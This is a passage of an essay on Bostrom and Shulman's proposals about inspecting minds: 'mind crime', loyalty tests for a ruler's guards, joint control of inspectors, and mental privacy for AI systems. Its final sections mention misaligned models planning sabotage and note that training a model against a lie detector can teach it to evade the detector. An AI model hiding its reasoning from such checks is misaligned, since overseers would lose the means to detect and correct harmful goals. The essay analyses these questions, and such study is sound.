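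Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could commit a crime within its own mind by imagining characters in so much detail that they were conscious, and then abusing them. They call this "mind crime" and conclude that regulators may need to monitor the private thoughts of such an AI. Such monitoring would conflict with the absolute right to freedom of thought in human rights treaties, which they accept would need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities.

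The argument for inspecting an AI's thoughts to protect the characters it imagines is sound if those characters can suffer. When a person imagines a murder, nobody dies, but an AI that creates a conscious victim has harmed someone. However, an inspector would have to decide which imagined characters are conscious, and philosophers don't agree on how to tell. Until they do, the police could justify reading any AI's thoughts by saying that a character in them might be suffering.

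Inspectors could commit the same crime by running conscious copies through staged crises, so a law against it would have to limit that testing too.

### Checking for loyalty

Even a brutal ruler needs other people to guard, arrest and shoot for him, and they might refuse, so he has to keep them reasonably content and avoid giving orders that many would disobey. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to accommodate the elite or the public. They add that governments might find it easier to go to war if they could prevent revolts against their war policies.

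Loyalty checks would remove much of this dependence, even if they were not very accurate. Suppose 50 of a ruler's 1,000 guards would join an uprising, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the loyal guards. If he dismisses everyone who fails, he loses 45 disloyal guards and 95 loyal ones. This is very unfair to the loyal guards, but only five of the remaining 860 are disloyal. That false positive rate should stop an employer or a court from using the test, but a despot would only have to recruit replacements.

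Conspiracies are especially vulnerable to inspection. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each must pass a test that catches only one plotter in five. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The ruler may need to catch only one of them to find the others. But if there are also 990 loyal officers and the test wrongly flags 10% of them, he must find about two plotters among 101 suspects. If he dismisses all the suspects, he makes enemies of 99 loyal officers who know how the army works.

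A ruler with digital guards could copy one who had passed every test, much as Shulman imagined. His guards would no longer have a thousand different consciences, any of which might object to an order. But they would share any flaw the tests had missed. An argument that could persuade one guard to desert could persuade all of them on the same day. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find weaknesses that affect every other copy. An opponent who stole one guard's file might therefore be able to turn all the guards against the ruler.

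The ruler would also depend on whoever runs the tests and the computers. He could test these people too, but someone has to conduct the last test. Loyalty checks therefore reduce the number of people who could stop him, perhaps to a handful of technicians, but not to zero.

### Limiting the inspectors

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that nobody build autonomous police or military forces unless several groups in society supervise and control them jointly. Joint control is probably the most important safeguard, because a ruler who holds all the computers can easily ignore the others. For example, a court, a legislature and an army might each hold part of a key, so that no inspection can happen unless two of them agree. The arrangement fails if one person appoints the heads of all three.

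Two-way inspection, which Brin recommended for cameras, would help citizens most if it began with the people in power. A minister who wanted to test officials for loyalty would first have to pass a corruption test run by somebody he could not dismiss. But judging by the record of polygraph testing, powerful people will probably look for exemptions. An employee who reads her employer's mind can't do much with what she learns if she needs the job.

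Publishing the inspector's code would let people see which crimes it looks for and notice if the list grew, but it would not stop a government from openly adding to the list.

Limiting a search to one purpose might work better with digital inspectors than with human ones. A human officer searching a computer for abused minds would remember any protest plans she found, while a digital inspector that forgot everything unrelated to abuse would leave the police with nothing else to use. But this protection would end if the government widened the search.

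A right to refuse inspection protects people less from employers than from a state, because an employer can hire someone else without punishing anyone. Workers therefore probably need rules about how employers use information as well as a right to withhold it.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes to it after seeing what the changes did. Suppose a government edits an emulated judge to make her loyal. She would no longer object, but a copy saved before the editing could. Someone other than the government must keep the saved copy, since the government could edit that too.

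### Mental privacy for present AI systems

The main argument against giving today's AI systems a right to mental privacy is that it would protect a model planning harm, such as sabotage. Bostrom and Shulman think misaligned AIs, meaning those with harmful goals, could for a time be dangerous enough to need close surveillance.

It is also unclear whether current models have any interest in privacy. Bostrom and Shulman say many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some existing systems having a little of both. But they also think dogs are probably conscious, and few people believe a dog would mind if someone read its thoughts. Asking the model doesn't help much, because its developer may have trained it to say it doesn't mind.

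The strongest arguments for restraint in inspecting AIs concern human privacy. When someone asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, the model's activations hold information about that person, so anyone who inspects them may learn the user's secrets. Bostrom and Shulman add that an AI able to work out someone's inner thoughts from their public behaviour might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. Such an AI would be inspecting people as well as being inspected, and people would have good reason to want somebody to check what it had inferred about them.

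Developers also have a practical reason not to penalize every bad thought they find, since training a model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector. This is a reason to limit how developers use what they read, but not to ban reading models' thoughts.

If models turn out to have interests, Bostrom and Shulman think people may owe them compensation for restrictions imposed for safety. They suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once close control is no longer necessary. Developers could then read their models now and still treat them fairly later. But each saved copy would remain readable for as long as it existed, so someone would have to make sure nobody opened it for any purpose other than compensation.
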